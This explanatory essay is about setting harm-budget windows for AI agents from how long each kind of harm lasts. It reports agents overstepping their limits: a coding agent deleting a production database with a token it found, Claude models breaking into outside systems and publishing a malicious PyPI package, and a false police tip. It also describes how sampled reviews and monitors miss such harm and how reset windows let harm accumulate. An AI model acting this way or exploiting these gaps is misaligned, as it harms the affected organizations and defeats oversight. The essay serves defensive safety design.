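# How long a budget window for an AI agent should be, given how long the harm it causes lasts

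## What a budget for an AI agent is, and what its window does

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as sending email or changing files, with little step-by-step human direction. One way to limit an agent is to give it a budget, which caps the total harm or risk it may cause before it must stop or ask a person. Most budgets have a window, a time rule that determines when past actions stop counting toward the cap.

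A company might use an agent to answer customers by email and allow it ten risky messages a day, where a risky message is one that carries customer data to someone outside the company. The count returns to zero at midnight. If the agent sends ten such messages on Monday, it may send ten more on Tuesday, but Monday's ten are still in their recipients' inboxes, and the recipients can still use the data just as they could on Monday.

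Agents with this kind of access are already in use. According to OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks* (2026), the AI model Claude can send Gmail messages without a person confirming each one if the user turns confirmation off. The OECD classed this as a hazard because no harm had occurred. OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026) describes a personal assistant in private testing that sent emails without its users' consent and kept reading inboxes after it had lost permission to do so. In *Safety Does Not Compose*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) count emails that leave the organization among an agent's irreversible actions, along with completed bank transfers and deleted records.

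### The parts of a budget

A *charge* is the amount an action takes from the budget, and it stands for the harm the action causes or risks. In the email case, each risky message has a charge of one. In a finer budget, the charge might be one for a message with a single phone number and fifty for a message with the whole customer list. The *cap* is the largest total of charges the budget allows at once, here ten. The *ledger* is the record of charges that still count against the cap. Before each message, the software around the agent adds the new charge to those in the ledger. If the sum exceeds the cap, the agent must stop or ask.

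Budgets with the same charges and the same cap can still behave very differently, because they differ in how charges leave the ledger.

Under a *fixed window*, the ledger resets to zero at the end of each set period, such as a calendar day. The agent can send ten messages at 11:50 p.m. and ten more at 12:10 a.m., so it sends twenty within twenty minutes and the ledger never rises above ten.

A *rolling window* always ends at the present moment. If the window is 24 hours long, each message drops out of the ledger exactly 24 hours after the agent sent it. The trick at midnight no longer works, because the agent can't send more than ten messages in any 24-hour period.

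In a fading budget, each charge shrinks gradually instead of disappearing all at once. The *budget half-life* is the time it takes for a charge to count for half as much. With a half-life of one day, ten messages sent at noon on Monday count as five at noon on Tuesday and as two and a half at noon on Wednesday. If the limit is ten, the agent can therefore send five more at noon on Tuesday.

In a *lifetime budget*, charges never expire. After ten risky messages the agent has used up its allowance, whether that took a day or a year. It regains room only through *clearance*, a decision to remove a charge from the ledger because there is evidence of repair or a human has approved it.

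A *reset* is any event that clears the ledger, such as the end of a day, the start of a new task, or a restart of the software if the ledger is kept only in memory. A budget of ten messages per task can be much looser than ten per day, because an agent that handles thirty tasks in a morning could send three hundred messages.

The table covers thirty days of the email agent's operation under each rule. It assumes that the agent uses all its remaining budget at noon every day and that nobody grants clearance.

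| Rule | When a message stops counting | Highest ledger | Risky messages sent in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window, calendar day | At midnight | 10 | 300 |
| Rolling window, 24 hours | 24 hours after sending | 10 | 300 |
| Budget half-life, one day | Its weight halves every day | 10 | 155 |
| Lifetime budget | Only on clearance | 10 | 10 |

At noon on the last day, the ledger is the same for all four agents. The rolling window does better than the fixed one at midnight, but it leaves just as many messages in the world.

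### Why a budget adds up small actions

The older way to control an agent is to check each action separately. Such checks can work perfectly and still not catch a total that is too high. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated a company with fifty purchasing agents. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000, and the company tolerated $250,000 of exposure in a trading day. A supplier's price jump then gave every agent good reason to buy at the same time. In all 300 runs, the separate checks approved every purchase and the company's exposure went over its limit, reaching 2.4 times the limit on average. The same checks were safe with ten agents, but with a thousand, exposure reached 48 times the limit.

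Mohammadi then added one shared ledger. Before each purchase went through, the ledger counted 52% of its value against the limit, a deliberately high estimate of the loss that would remain after refunds and cancellations. No run exceeded the limit. When an attacker split a $1.5 million transfer into many small ones, the separate checks let the full amount through. The ledger stopped the transfers at $459,000, however small each one was, because it counted exposure rather than the number of orders.

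This simulation's result depends on many agents doing the same thing at the same time. Mohammadi looked for that pattern in published records of agents working on test tasks. When several agents came across the same planted instruction, on average 84% of them took the same outside action. So the assumption looks reasonable, at least for agents that read the same material.

The same reasoning applies to one agent working alone. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a single risk budget for all the steps of a task. Before each step, the software estimates how bad the step's worst plausible outcomes would be and compares that with the remaining budget, so a risky early step leaves less room for later ones. In one set of tests with Llama3-70B, the method cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 45.5% to about 14%, compared with 34.5% under the best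 rival defense. The shared budget is only one part of the method, and its contribution to these results is hard to isolate. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that a military agent's tool calls can together commit a force to something it cannot take back, even when each call is minor and authorized.

### The windows in use in 2026

*AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives the most explicit advice on windows for agents. It recommends limits at three scales, all enforced before the agent acts. A limit per cycle, meaning one round of the agent's reasoning loop, catches a runaway loop. A limit per task caps the total work behind a single user request, and a limit per day catches use that stays high for hours. All three are meant to control spending. AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization*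 likewise describes the least mature organization as one that discovers its overruns when the monthly invoice arrives. Microsoft has a similar tool for controlling cost, which keeps a ledger for each run of an agent.

Cloud and model providers mostly use monthly budget windows. Google Cloud introduced monthly spend caps in July 2026. According to its *Manage spend cap budgets*, a service that reaches its cap pauses, then resumes automatically on the first of the next month, when its recorded spending resets to zero. Under Anthropic's *Rate limits*, most customers have a monthly cap of between $500 and $200,000, and a customer who reaches it must wait until midnight UTC on the first of the next month or request a higher cap. The hard limits in OpenAI's *Spend limits* and the workspace caps in Mistral's *Usage limits* also reset at the start of the next monthly period. AWS is a partial exception.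 It pauses the whole project and instructs customers to raise the limit to reactivate it.

Agents are one reason people want such caps. Willison (2026), in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, argues that coding agents make it so easy to start paid services that every provider should, by default, cut customers off when their spending reaches a set monthly amount. He is concerned about surprise bills of $10,000 or more.

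Rolling windows are common for email. Google lets a paying Gmail user at an organization send 2,000 messages in any rolling 24-hour period. According to AWS's *Managing your Amazon SES sending limits*, Amazon's bulk email service counts the messages from the previous 24 hours each time a customer tries to send another. These limits are closer to the email agent's budget than any spending cap, but they exist to keep mail systems healthy and to stop other providers from blocking the sender. A message that leaks a customer list counts as one of the 2,000, the same as any other message. AgentMail (2026), which provides email accounts for agents, temporarily lost its ability to send. It then began to monitor sending across related accounts so that customers could not escape a limit by opening new accounts, where the count starts at zero, as it does each day under a fixed daily limit.

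Safety tools for agents also have windows, though their makers seldom describe them that way. Wu and colleagues report that every such defense they know of resets its record of risk when a run of the agent ends. This is in effect a per-task window, and it arose because engineers built the tools around single tasks. Research proposals vary more. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) also sets the budget per run, but draws on it only when a branch of the agent's work gains the power to do something irreversible, so searching inside a sealed test environment uses none of it. Mohammadi uses a trading day in the simulation and otherwise leaves the length to whoever sets the budget, noting that short windows limit bursts and long ones limit campaigns. Sahoo proposes what amounts to a lifetime budget, in which every tool call adds a score between zero and one, and the agent pauses for a human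 once the total reaches a level its commander has chosen.

### A spending budget and a harm budget

Monthly and daily windows suit money and computing because the resource is available again when a new period starts. A department gets a new month's funds, and a server that was fully busy at noon has its whole capacity again at 12:01. Resetting the ledger to zero is therefore accurate. Anthropic's limits on request rates match the resource even more closely because the allowance refills continuously instead of all at once.

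Harm the agent has already caused remains when its budget resets at midnight. The email agent's ten messages are still in their recipients' inboxes the next day, and any further data leak would affect the same customers.

A money budget also has a safeguard, because a lasting cost keeps appearing in the ledger until somebody deals with it. If an agent starts a server in January and forgets about it, the server costs money again in February and appears on February's bill. Google Cloud warns that storage and similar standing resources continue to incur charges even while a spend cap is in force. A harm budget normally counts an action only once, when the agent takes it. If a file leaks in January, February's ledger has no entry for it, even though the leak does no less damage that month.

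Mohammadi's design charges the budget for the loss expected to remain after every refund, cancellation and recovery, but still replenishes the budget at the end of the window. This may be sensible for a trading desk, since traders can offset today's position tomorrow, but there is usually no way to offset a data leak.

### Outstanding harm and the ledger

Anyone setting or judging a window has to distinguish outstanding harm from the ledger. *Outstanding harm* is all the harm the agent has caused that has neither ended nor been repaired. The ledger is the total of charges that still count. The company cares about outstanding harm but can seldom observe it directly, so it relies on the ledger, and the budget works only as well as the ledger matches outstanding harm.

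The ledger can understate harm from the moment of the charge, if the charge is too small. When Mohammadi set charges at half their proper size, 32% of runs went over the limit while the ledger showed nothing wrong. Setting charges accurately fixes this problem, but changing the window does not.

The ledger can also stop matching the harm later, if a charge leaves it before the harm has ended. This can happen even in a design where charges don't expire. In Sahoo's worked example, a group of surveillance drones has 71% of its budget for irreversible actions unused at minute 33. At minute 45, when the only listed event is a scheduled status check, the mission's overall control score is 0.86. Sahoo defines that score so that it can't exceed the unused share of the budget, so the used share must have fallen from 29% to at most 14%. At least half of the recorded harm has therefore left the ledger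 in twelve minutes, although the ledger's formula only adds.

A window can also be too long. Suppose one of the email agent's messages revealed a customer's temporary door code, and the code expired that evening. A lifetime budget would still include the charge for that message a year later, and might block useful work because of a harm that no longer exists.

At midnight on Monday, the email agent's ledger is at zero. If all ten messages contained codes that had expired by then, zero is correct. If they contained customers' medical details, the outstanding harm is the same as it was a minute earlier, and by the end of the month it may be thirty times as large, even though the ledger is at zero every midnight. The rule and the record are the same in both cases. Whether a low ledger shows that outstanding harm is low depends on *persistence*, the time from an action until its harm has ended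 or someone has repaired it. Persistence differs enormously from one kind of harm to another.

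## How long different kinds of harm last

One action can cause several harms that last for different lengths of time. If an agent puts the password to a customer database into public code, the company is exposed until someone changes the password. If a stranger has already used the password to copy the customer list, they still have the copy after the password is changed. Each kind of harm therefore needs its own estimate of how long it will last, based on what could end it.

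### Three ways a harm ends

Some harms end on their own. The door code that the email agent revealed expired by evening, and its expiry time was known in advance. Website certificates also have a fixed expiry date. Until then, a certificate proves a site's identity to browsers, and anyone who holds its private key can impersonate the site. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), an annual study by a company that scans code for leaked passwords and keys, describes joint work with Google that matched leaked private keys to certificates. Half of the keys belonged to a valid certificate when they leaked. By September 2025 only 2,600 of the certificates were still valid, probably because most of the others had expired.

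Other harms last until somebody repairs them. GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 emails about the exposed certificates to 600 organizations, and fewer than 10% got a response. The exposure ended only when the authorities that issued the certificates revoked them. For such harms, persistence is the detection delay (how long until someone responsible learns of the harm) plus the recovery time (how long the repair then takes). If nobody misses a deleted file for three days and restoring it takes one more, the harm lasts four days.

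Some harms never end, because nobody can undo them. A company can't make a stranger forget a customer's diagnosis, and it can't prove that no copy of a leaked file remains. Such a harm has no typical duration, and if it has lasted two years so far, that is only a minimum.

A repairable harm can become permanent. A company can restore a deleted file only until its provider erases the backup. Anyone estimating how long a harm will last should therefore record both how long the repair usually takes and how long it remains possible.

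### Outages and degraded services

Outages are the easiest harm to measure, because monitoring software records when a service stops and when it works again. Railway, a company that hosts other companies' software and databases, had one outage of about 10 minutes (*Services Outage*) and another of 34 minutes (*GCP edge network connectivity issues in the EU region*). An outage in May 2026 lasted much longer. According to Railway (2026), Google Cloud had suspended Railway's account, and engineers had to restore disks, computers and networking separately, which added several hours. No agent caused these outages, and a few incidents at one company are a small sample, but minutes to hours is a reasonable first estimate for a service whose operators are watching it.

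An outage can cause harm that outlasts it. In *CRITICAL DATA LOSS* (2026), a Railway customer describes an outage of about 90 minutes in August 2026. When the service returned, the file holding guests' replies to an invitation was empty, and the customer had no other copy. If the outage emptied the file, which is unconfirmed, it caused a permanent loss of data.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and customers. In April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test copy of the system when a login credential failed. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume hosted by Railway. It deleted the volume in nine seconds, using an access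 token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database, and the backups that PocketOS could see disappeared with it.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The next morning, a Saturday, people came to collect their cars, and the rental businesses had no record of these people. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, which got the software running again but without the bookings or signups made since. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and email. He wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

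The 30 hours in later accounts comes from that post, where Crane counted from the deletion to the time of writing. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes a 30-hour outage, and Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) describes a 30-hour crisis. The full outage was shorter, because the software was already running on the old backup when Crane wrote the post. The data loss lasted longer than 30 hours, since three months of data were still missing at that point.

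The data was restored on Sunday. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, got it restored within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper also gave 30 minutes, counted from when he and Crane connected. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) shows Crane's message about the recovery dated Monday, April 27, which could reflect a different time zone.

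The accounts also give different dates for the deletion. Cybersecurity News gives "Friday, April 25", but April 25 was a Saturday. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database both give April 24, which fits Crane's post placing the deletion one day after a Railway announcement of April 23. The recent data was therefore missing for about two days, although restoring it took half an hour. Most of the recovery time was spent reaching someone who could do the repair.

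Crane wrote that the agent had deleted the backups along with the volume. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says instead that the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. He reports that PocketOS got all its data back, while Tom's Hardware calls the recovery "apparently" full.

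Even a full recovery left some harm. Before getting the data back, Crane wrote that he expected to spend weeks matching payment records to customer accounts that no longer existed. The recovery may have shortened that work, but it could not undo the Saturday the rental businesses spent working without their records.

### DataTalks.Club, and deletions without a copy

Two months earlier another coding agent, Claude Code, had deleted the course platform of DataTalks.Club, which held two and a half years of students' homework and projects. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev blames himself for letting the agent run Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure according to a record of what exists. The record was on an old laptop, so the agent began creating systems that already existed. Grigorev stopped it after it had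 made some duplicates, and gave it the old record while it was cleaning them up. The agent then used Terraform to destroy what the record listed, which was the live platform.

This happened at about 11 p.m. on Thursday, February 26, 2026. By about 12:30 a.m., AWS support staff had found a database snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see from his own account. He restored the data with help from AWS (Fortune, 2026), and the platform was back about 23 hours later, at about 10 p.m. on Friday. Its table of answers alone had 1,943,200 rows.

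In both cases the customer's own backups seemed to be gone, but the provider had a copy that the customer couldn't see. The repair took far longer at DataTalks.Club than at PocketOS, but the harm there lasted about half as long. Grigorev had paid for faster support, which added about 10% to his bill, and he knew within two hours that a copy existed.

These two recoveries are probably better than most companies can expect, so a budget shouldn't assume them. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a Railway customer posting as docrocket-mad was told that Railway could do nothing unless the customer had made or enabled backups. The customer objected that Railway had described its disaster backups as covering everyone. Crane's post, by contrast, had millions of views and reached the chief executive.

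In October 2026 a Swedish television production lost the finished edit of a whole season. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, the backup system had failed too, so the editors had to repeat months of work, cutting the season again from raw footage. Sources for the newspaper Aftonbladet blamed an AI agent with access to the server, while the broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor". When Google Cloud deleted the retirement fund UniSuper's systems in 2024, the loss was not permanent. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* credits a backup that the fund kept with a different provider.

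Deleted data can quickly become unrecoverable. Until the PocketOS incident, customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through Railway's dashboard, but a deletion made through its API took effect immediately. Abdelwahab reports that the 48-hour period now applies to both. It covers volumes that a customer deletes but not volumes that a customer wipes, according to a reply to muckenhammer-create (2026) in *Production Data Loss*. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the loss becomes permanent at 6 p.m. on Sunday, possibly before anyone is back at work.

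### Leaked keys and copied personal data

A key is a string of characters that gives software access to a service, as a password does for a person. Agents that write code can leak keys by leaving them in files that become public. GitGuardian found that 3.2% of the public code changes made with Claude Code in 2025 exposed a key or password, compared with 1.5% of all public changes. By December, Claude Code's rate had fallen to about the human rate.

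Leaked keys often keep working for years. GitGuardian retested keys it had confirmed as working in 2022 and found that nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and more than 64% in January 2026. Its explanation is that replacing a key is risky. Copies of the key sit in build systems, packaged software and outside suppliers' systems, and a team that misses one may break its own product, so many teams do nothing.

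In *74% of publicly leaked keys are never revoked*, Leon followed 10,000 working keys for 31 days after each appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in autumn 2023, and 74% still worked at the end. A month is too short to support the "never" in the title, but most owners who revoked a key did so in the first three days. Leon also found that more than half of the keys that disappeared from GitHub still worked. Their owners had removed the file, which made the leak look fixed, but had left the key active.

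*Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) found 1,748 working keys exposed across 10 million live websites. Older copies of the same pages showed that the keys had been exposed for 12 months on average, with a range of 1 to 60 months. Both the average and the maximum underestimate the total exposure, because the keys were still exposed and working when the researchers found them, and the search went back only five years. About half of the exposed keys were gone within two weeks after the researchers notified the owners, so at least those owners had left them up mostly because they didn't know they were exposed.

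Replacing a leaked key ends the access it gave, but strangers may already have used it. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* cites the security company Cybenari's figures on how soon someone first tried a leaked key. The fastest attempt came after 127 seconds on GitHub and in under a minute on npm, a public library of software packages. On DockerHub, where developers share packaged software, it came after almost a week.

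Suppose an agent publishes a database key at 9:00, a stranger copies the customer list at 9:03, and the company replaces the key at 9:30. The harm from the exposed key lasts 30 minutes, but the harm from the copied list has no end date. Demir and colleagues recount a similar case at Uber in 2016. Attackers found an Amazon key in code on GitHub and used it to reach the private data of 57 million people. A new key would have blocked further access, but the attackers would still have had whatever they had copied.

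A ledger needs two charges for a leaked key, one that someone can clear when the key stops working and another for any data that strangers may have copied in the meantime. Some copied data loses its value, as when a payment card expires or a customer changes phone numbers, but a date of birth or a medical history doesn't. No study measures how long misuse of such lasting data continues.

### Messages sent to outsiders

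Whether a sender can take back an email depends mostly on where it went. For Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organizations, Office 365 for IT Pros' *Exchange Online Rolls Out Improved Message Recall* (2023) cites a 2019 Microsoft figure of 800,000 recall attempts a day, 40% of which succeeded. Microsoft later rebuilt the feature and reported a success rate above 90%. According to Microsoft's *Exchange Online Message Recall Updates* (2024), a sender can recall a message for up to 365 days by default, and an administrator can set the limit anywhere from five minutes to ten years.

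These figures apply to messages within one organization. Microsoft designed recall not to work on messages to external recipients, and that was the most common reason recalls failed. Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026) announced that, from August 2026, an organization can let senders at other organizations recall messages from its mailboxes. The feature is off by default and works only for senders' organizations on an approved list. The email agent's risky messages all go outside the company, so the period for recall is usually zero.

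Recall also removes a message only from the mailbox, so recipients who have already read it still know its contents. Microsoft added an optional notice for recipients because some were confused when a message they had read disappeared.

A follow-up message can repair some mistakes. If the agent quotes a customer the wrong price, the harm may end when the customer reads the correction, as long as they haven't already relied on the wrong price. But if the agent reveals another customer's diagnosis, a follow-up message can't undo the disclosure. Two emails sent in the same minute can therefore need very different estimates of how long their harm will last.

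### Payments and contracts

The evidence is thinnest for payments. Wu and colleagues count bank transfers as irreversible, and Mohammadi estimates the loss left after refunds, but neither measures how long recovery takes. In the PocketOS case, Crane expected weeks of work on the billing records, but that harm came from lost accounts, not a mistaken payment.

The deadline for disputing a mistaken payment is easier to find than how long the loss lasts. In the United States, the Fair Credit Billing Act gives a consumer 60 days from the first statement showing a credit card error to dispute it. A company whose agent paid from a business account may have to rely on its bank's terms instead. Either deadline shows how long the payer has to seek a refund, but the money may come back much sooner or not at all. Whoever sets the budget can get better figures from the company's accounts by measuring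 how long each mistaken payment took to be refunded and also counting those that never were.

The harm from an unneeded contract usually lasts as long as the contract's terms specify. If an agent signs up for a 12-month service that the company doesn't need, the harm lasts 12 months unless the contract or the supplier allows earlier cancellation. If the contract renews automatically, the harm continues until someone cancels the contract.

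### Why an average misleads

A single average can be a poor summary of how long harms last. Suppose a company follows ten harms for a year each. Five end after 1, 2, 5, 12 and 20 hours, and three end after 2, 3 and 20 days. The last two are copied customer lists, which strangers still have at the end of the year.

If the company counts the last two as lasting one year each, the average is 76 days, but none of the ten harms lasted close to that long. The average also depends on when the company stops measuring. After two years, it would be 149 days for the same harms. Leaving out the two ongoing harms is worse, because that excludes the most serious cases and lowers the average to a little over three days.

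A *survival curve* avoids these problems. It gives the share of harms still present after each length of time. Each point on the curve is the number of harms that lasted longer than a given time, divided by the total number of harms. In this table, each square is one of the ten harms.

| Time since the action | Harms still present | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ■■■■■■■■■■ | 100% |
| 6 hours | ■■■■■■■ | 70% |
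| 1 day | ■■■■■ | 50% |
| 1 week | ■■■ | 30% |
| 30 days | ■■ | 20% |
| 1 year | ■■ | 20% |

With a 24-hour rolling window, half of such harms would still be present when their charges left the ledger. A 30-day window would reduce that share to 20%, but a one-year window would not reduce it further.

Real records include recent harms, and a harm that began last week hasn't had time to last a month. For each duration on the curve, the company should count only harms that began at least that long ago, whether or not they have ended. Otherwise an agent that started work last month will seem to cause only short harms.

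GitGuardian's figures come close to a survival curve for leaked keys. Of the working keys that leaked in 2025, 77% still worked when the company tested them for its 2026 study. The share was 70% for keys from 2024, 66% for 2023 and 64% for 2022. It falls by 23 points in roughly the first year and by only 13 more over the next three. The comparison is approximate because each figure comes from a different batch of keys, but the 2022 batch declined just as slowly when GitGuardian tested it twice. Leon's sample dropped faster, by 26% in one month, so the exact share of keys that survive is uncertain. In both sets of figures, though, owners either replace a key early or tend to leave it for years.

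The estimates below are separate for each kind of harm because a single curve for all of an agent's harms would hide the differences between them. In the invented example, the curve for the eight short harms reaches zero after 20 days, while the curve for the copied lists stays at 100%. If the agent then caused a hundred brief outages, the combined curve would look much better even though the lists would be just as exposed.

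| Kind of harm | What ends it | Typical persistence | Long persistence | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage or degraded service | Restoring the service | Minutes to hours | A day or more | Moderate: precise records, but few incidents |
| Deleted data, copy exists | Restoring the copy | One to two days | Weeks, if records need matching by hand | Limited: two detailed cases, both unusually fortunate |
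| Deleted data, no copy | Redoing the work, where possible | Months | Permanent | Weak: scattered reports |
| Leaked key | Revoking or replacing the key | More than three years | Over four years | Strong for keys in public code |
| Copied personal data | Usually nothing | Indefinite | Permanent | Reasoning only; no measured durations |
| Message to an outsider | A correction, if the harm is a mistake; usually nothing, if it is a disclosure | Until the correction, or indefinite | Permanent | Good on recall limits; none on duration of harm |
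| Mistaken payment | A refund or successful dispute | Unknown; use the company's own records | Permanent once the chance of recovery closes | Weak: deadlines, but no measured durations |
| Unwanted contract | End of the term, or cancellation | The term or notice period | Until someone cancels a renewing contract | Good for a specific contract, which states its term |

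## How long harm goes unnoticed

PocketOS noticed its missing database within minutes, but when an agent discloses something to the wrong person, months can pass before anyone at the company knows. This delay makes the harm last longer. It also means the agent can do more harm, because nobody has a reason to stop it until they know something is wrong, and until then it gets a new budget every time the window resets.

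### How many budgets fit into the delay

Suppose the email agent sends customers' details to a wrong address at noon every day from March 1, using its full daily budget of ten risky messages each time. The company finds out just after noon on March 15. By then the agent has used 15 daily budgets and sent 150 messages without exceeding its limit.

In general, if the agent can spend a full budget every *W* days and someone notices the harm after *D* days, the number of budgets it can spend before anyone reacts is at most

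floor(*D*/*W*) + 1

where "floor" means rounding down to a whole number. The added one is the budget the agent spent at the start. In the example *D* is 14 and *W* is 1, which gives 15. With the same cap on a weekly window, the agent could have spent three budgets, or 30 messages.

The formula is exact for a rolling window. A fixed window can allow one more budget than the formula gives when *D* is not a whole number of windows, because the agent can use one budget just before a reset and another just after it. Under a fading budget, an agent that uses its allowance as soon as it becomes available will use about 1 + 0.69 × *D*/*H* times the cap, where *H* is the half-life. With a half-life of one day and a delay of 14 days, that is 10.7 times the cap, or 107 messages. A lifetime budget allows one cap's worth of actions, however long the delay.

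*D* has to run until the agent stops. If an employee notices the wrong address on Friday evening but the person who can switch the agent off is away until Monday, *D* includes the weekend.

The formula gives an upper limit. Real totals will usually be lower, because the formula assumes that the agent uses its full budget and that causing more harm doesn't get it caught sooner. In practice, 150 misdirected messages are more likely to bring a complaint than one.

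### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on the Philadelphia police website for unsolved murders. It falsely claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting "anything destructive", but not submitting forms.

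Anthropic reportedly found the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on October 7, after 81 days. The July and October dates are well supported. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) attributes the July date to Anthropic, and the police say they knew nothing until Anthropic contacted them in October. The September date comes from the police, who were repeating what Anthropic had told them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, lists the submission of sensitive forms among four kinds of unintended behavior and rates the real-world impact of all known cases as minimal.

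A delay of 72 days spans up to 73 daily budgets, so an agent with the email agent's cap of ten could take up to 730 risky actions in that time. There are no reports of a second tip to the police, and the one that Claude sent was marked as spam and never reached investigators. The harm was small, but it took ten weeks for anyone to find that out.

The two delays in this case have different uses. Anthropic could stop the agent, so 72 days is the right figure for counting budgets. Only the police could remove the tip from their records or warn investigators about it, so the repair could not begin until day 81. A company that records detection delays should therefore note both when it learned of the harm and when the people who could repair it learned.

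Anthropic had a log of the test from the first night. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the company had been reviewing old test transcripts since July, starting with cybersecurity tests and ending with lower-risk ones like this. It also relays press reports that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form, one in May and 19 in August. The government processed none of them. If those dates are right, the agents repeated the mistake 19 times about three months after first making it.

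### Break-ins that Anthropic found months later

Other incidents at Anthropic went unnoticed for longer. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems. Anthropic then searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents and published the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Among 141,006 test runs, it found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

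The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and Anthropic learned of it between 85 and 114 days later. Once it began searching, on Thursday, July 23, it identified all three incidents by Friday. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that Thursday and notified the organizations the following Monday. The two organizations it could reach had not noticed the incidents.

On September 9, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which had happened in January and which it had found in August, six to eight months later. The company had used an AI agent for the July search to save time, and the agent missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. Staff found these transcripts while gathering material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models.

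Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It scanned them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. That is good evidence about break-ins over the internet, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of harm, such as the false tip, which came to light 19 days after Anthropic published this result. Anthropic considers the tip much less severe than the four incidents, so it doesn't contradict the result.

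In one of the July incidents, a Claude model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of software for the Python programming language. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, and by then it had run on 15 real systems. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. Even so, the model gained access to one company's live database.

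PyPI removed the package within an hour, which ended its spread, but nobody at Anthropic learned of the removal. The agent carried on and was preparing another malicious package when its session timed out. An outsider's quick response should count as detection only if it reaches someone who can stop the agent. By that standard, the harm went undetected until July 24.

The runs in the four incidents each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. All had ended long before anyone looked, so a per-run budget would have reset before the company knew of any harm to count against it.

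### Why a complete log was not enough

Companies usually have a better record of what their agent did than of what a burglar did, but they still have to review it. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), before July the company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it ran automated reviews on a sample of the transcripts afterward.

A company that relies on sampling should expect to catch frequent mistakes early, but rare ones late or not at all. The three July incidents involved six runs out of 141,006. A reviewer who read a random 10% of the runs would have had a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of missing all six. If the harm had occurred in only one run, the chance of missing it would have been 90%.

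Anthropic has since added a live monitor to its tests. If it detects an attempt to escape the test environment, or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. For these events, the delay should fall from months to seconds. Anthropic reports that its live monitors reliably catch the behavior seen in the incidents. But in its tests, monitors that review the model's reasoning afterward missed the malicious package, because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. So a company can't assume that automatic review has shortened the delay until it has tested the monitor on the kind of harm in question.

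### What figures for ordinary break-ins can tell us

Security companies have for years measured dwell time in ordinary break-ins, meaning the time an intruder spends in a network before anyone detects them. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days in the 2025 investigations by Mandiant, Google's security consulting business, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get jobs at foreign companies under false identities. In 52% of the investigations, the organization itself found the first evidence. In the rest, it learned from someone outside.

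A company can sometimes contain a problem quickly once it knows about it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case in which a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. They had access for several weeks before an outside tip reached the company, which then contained the problem within 90 minutes. People caused this incident, not an agent, but the gap between detection time and response time is relevant to an agent's budget. Noticing the problem sooner could have saved weeks, compared with at most 90 minutes from responding faster.

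Mandiant's figures apply only partly to AI agents, whose harm may be noticed sooner. Intruders try to hide, whereas Anthropic found that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions in the four incidents. The company that runs an agent can also log everything the agent does from the start.

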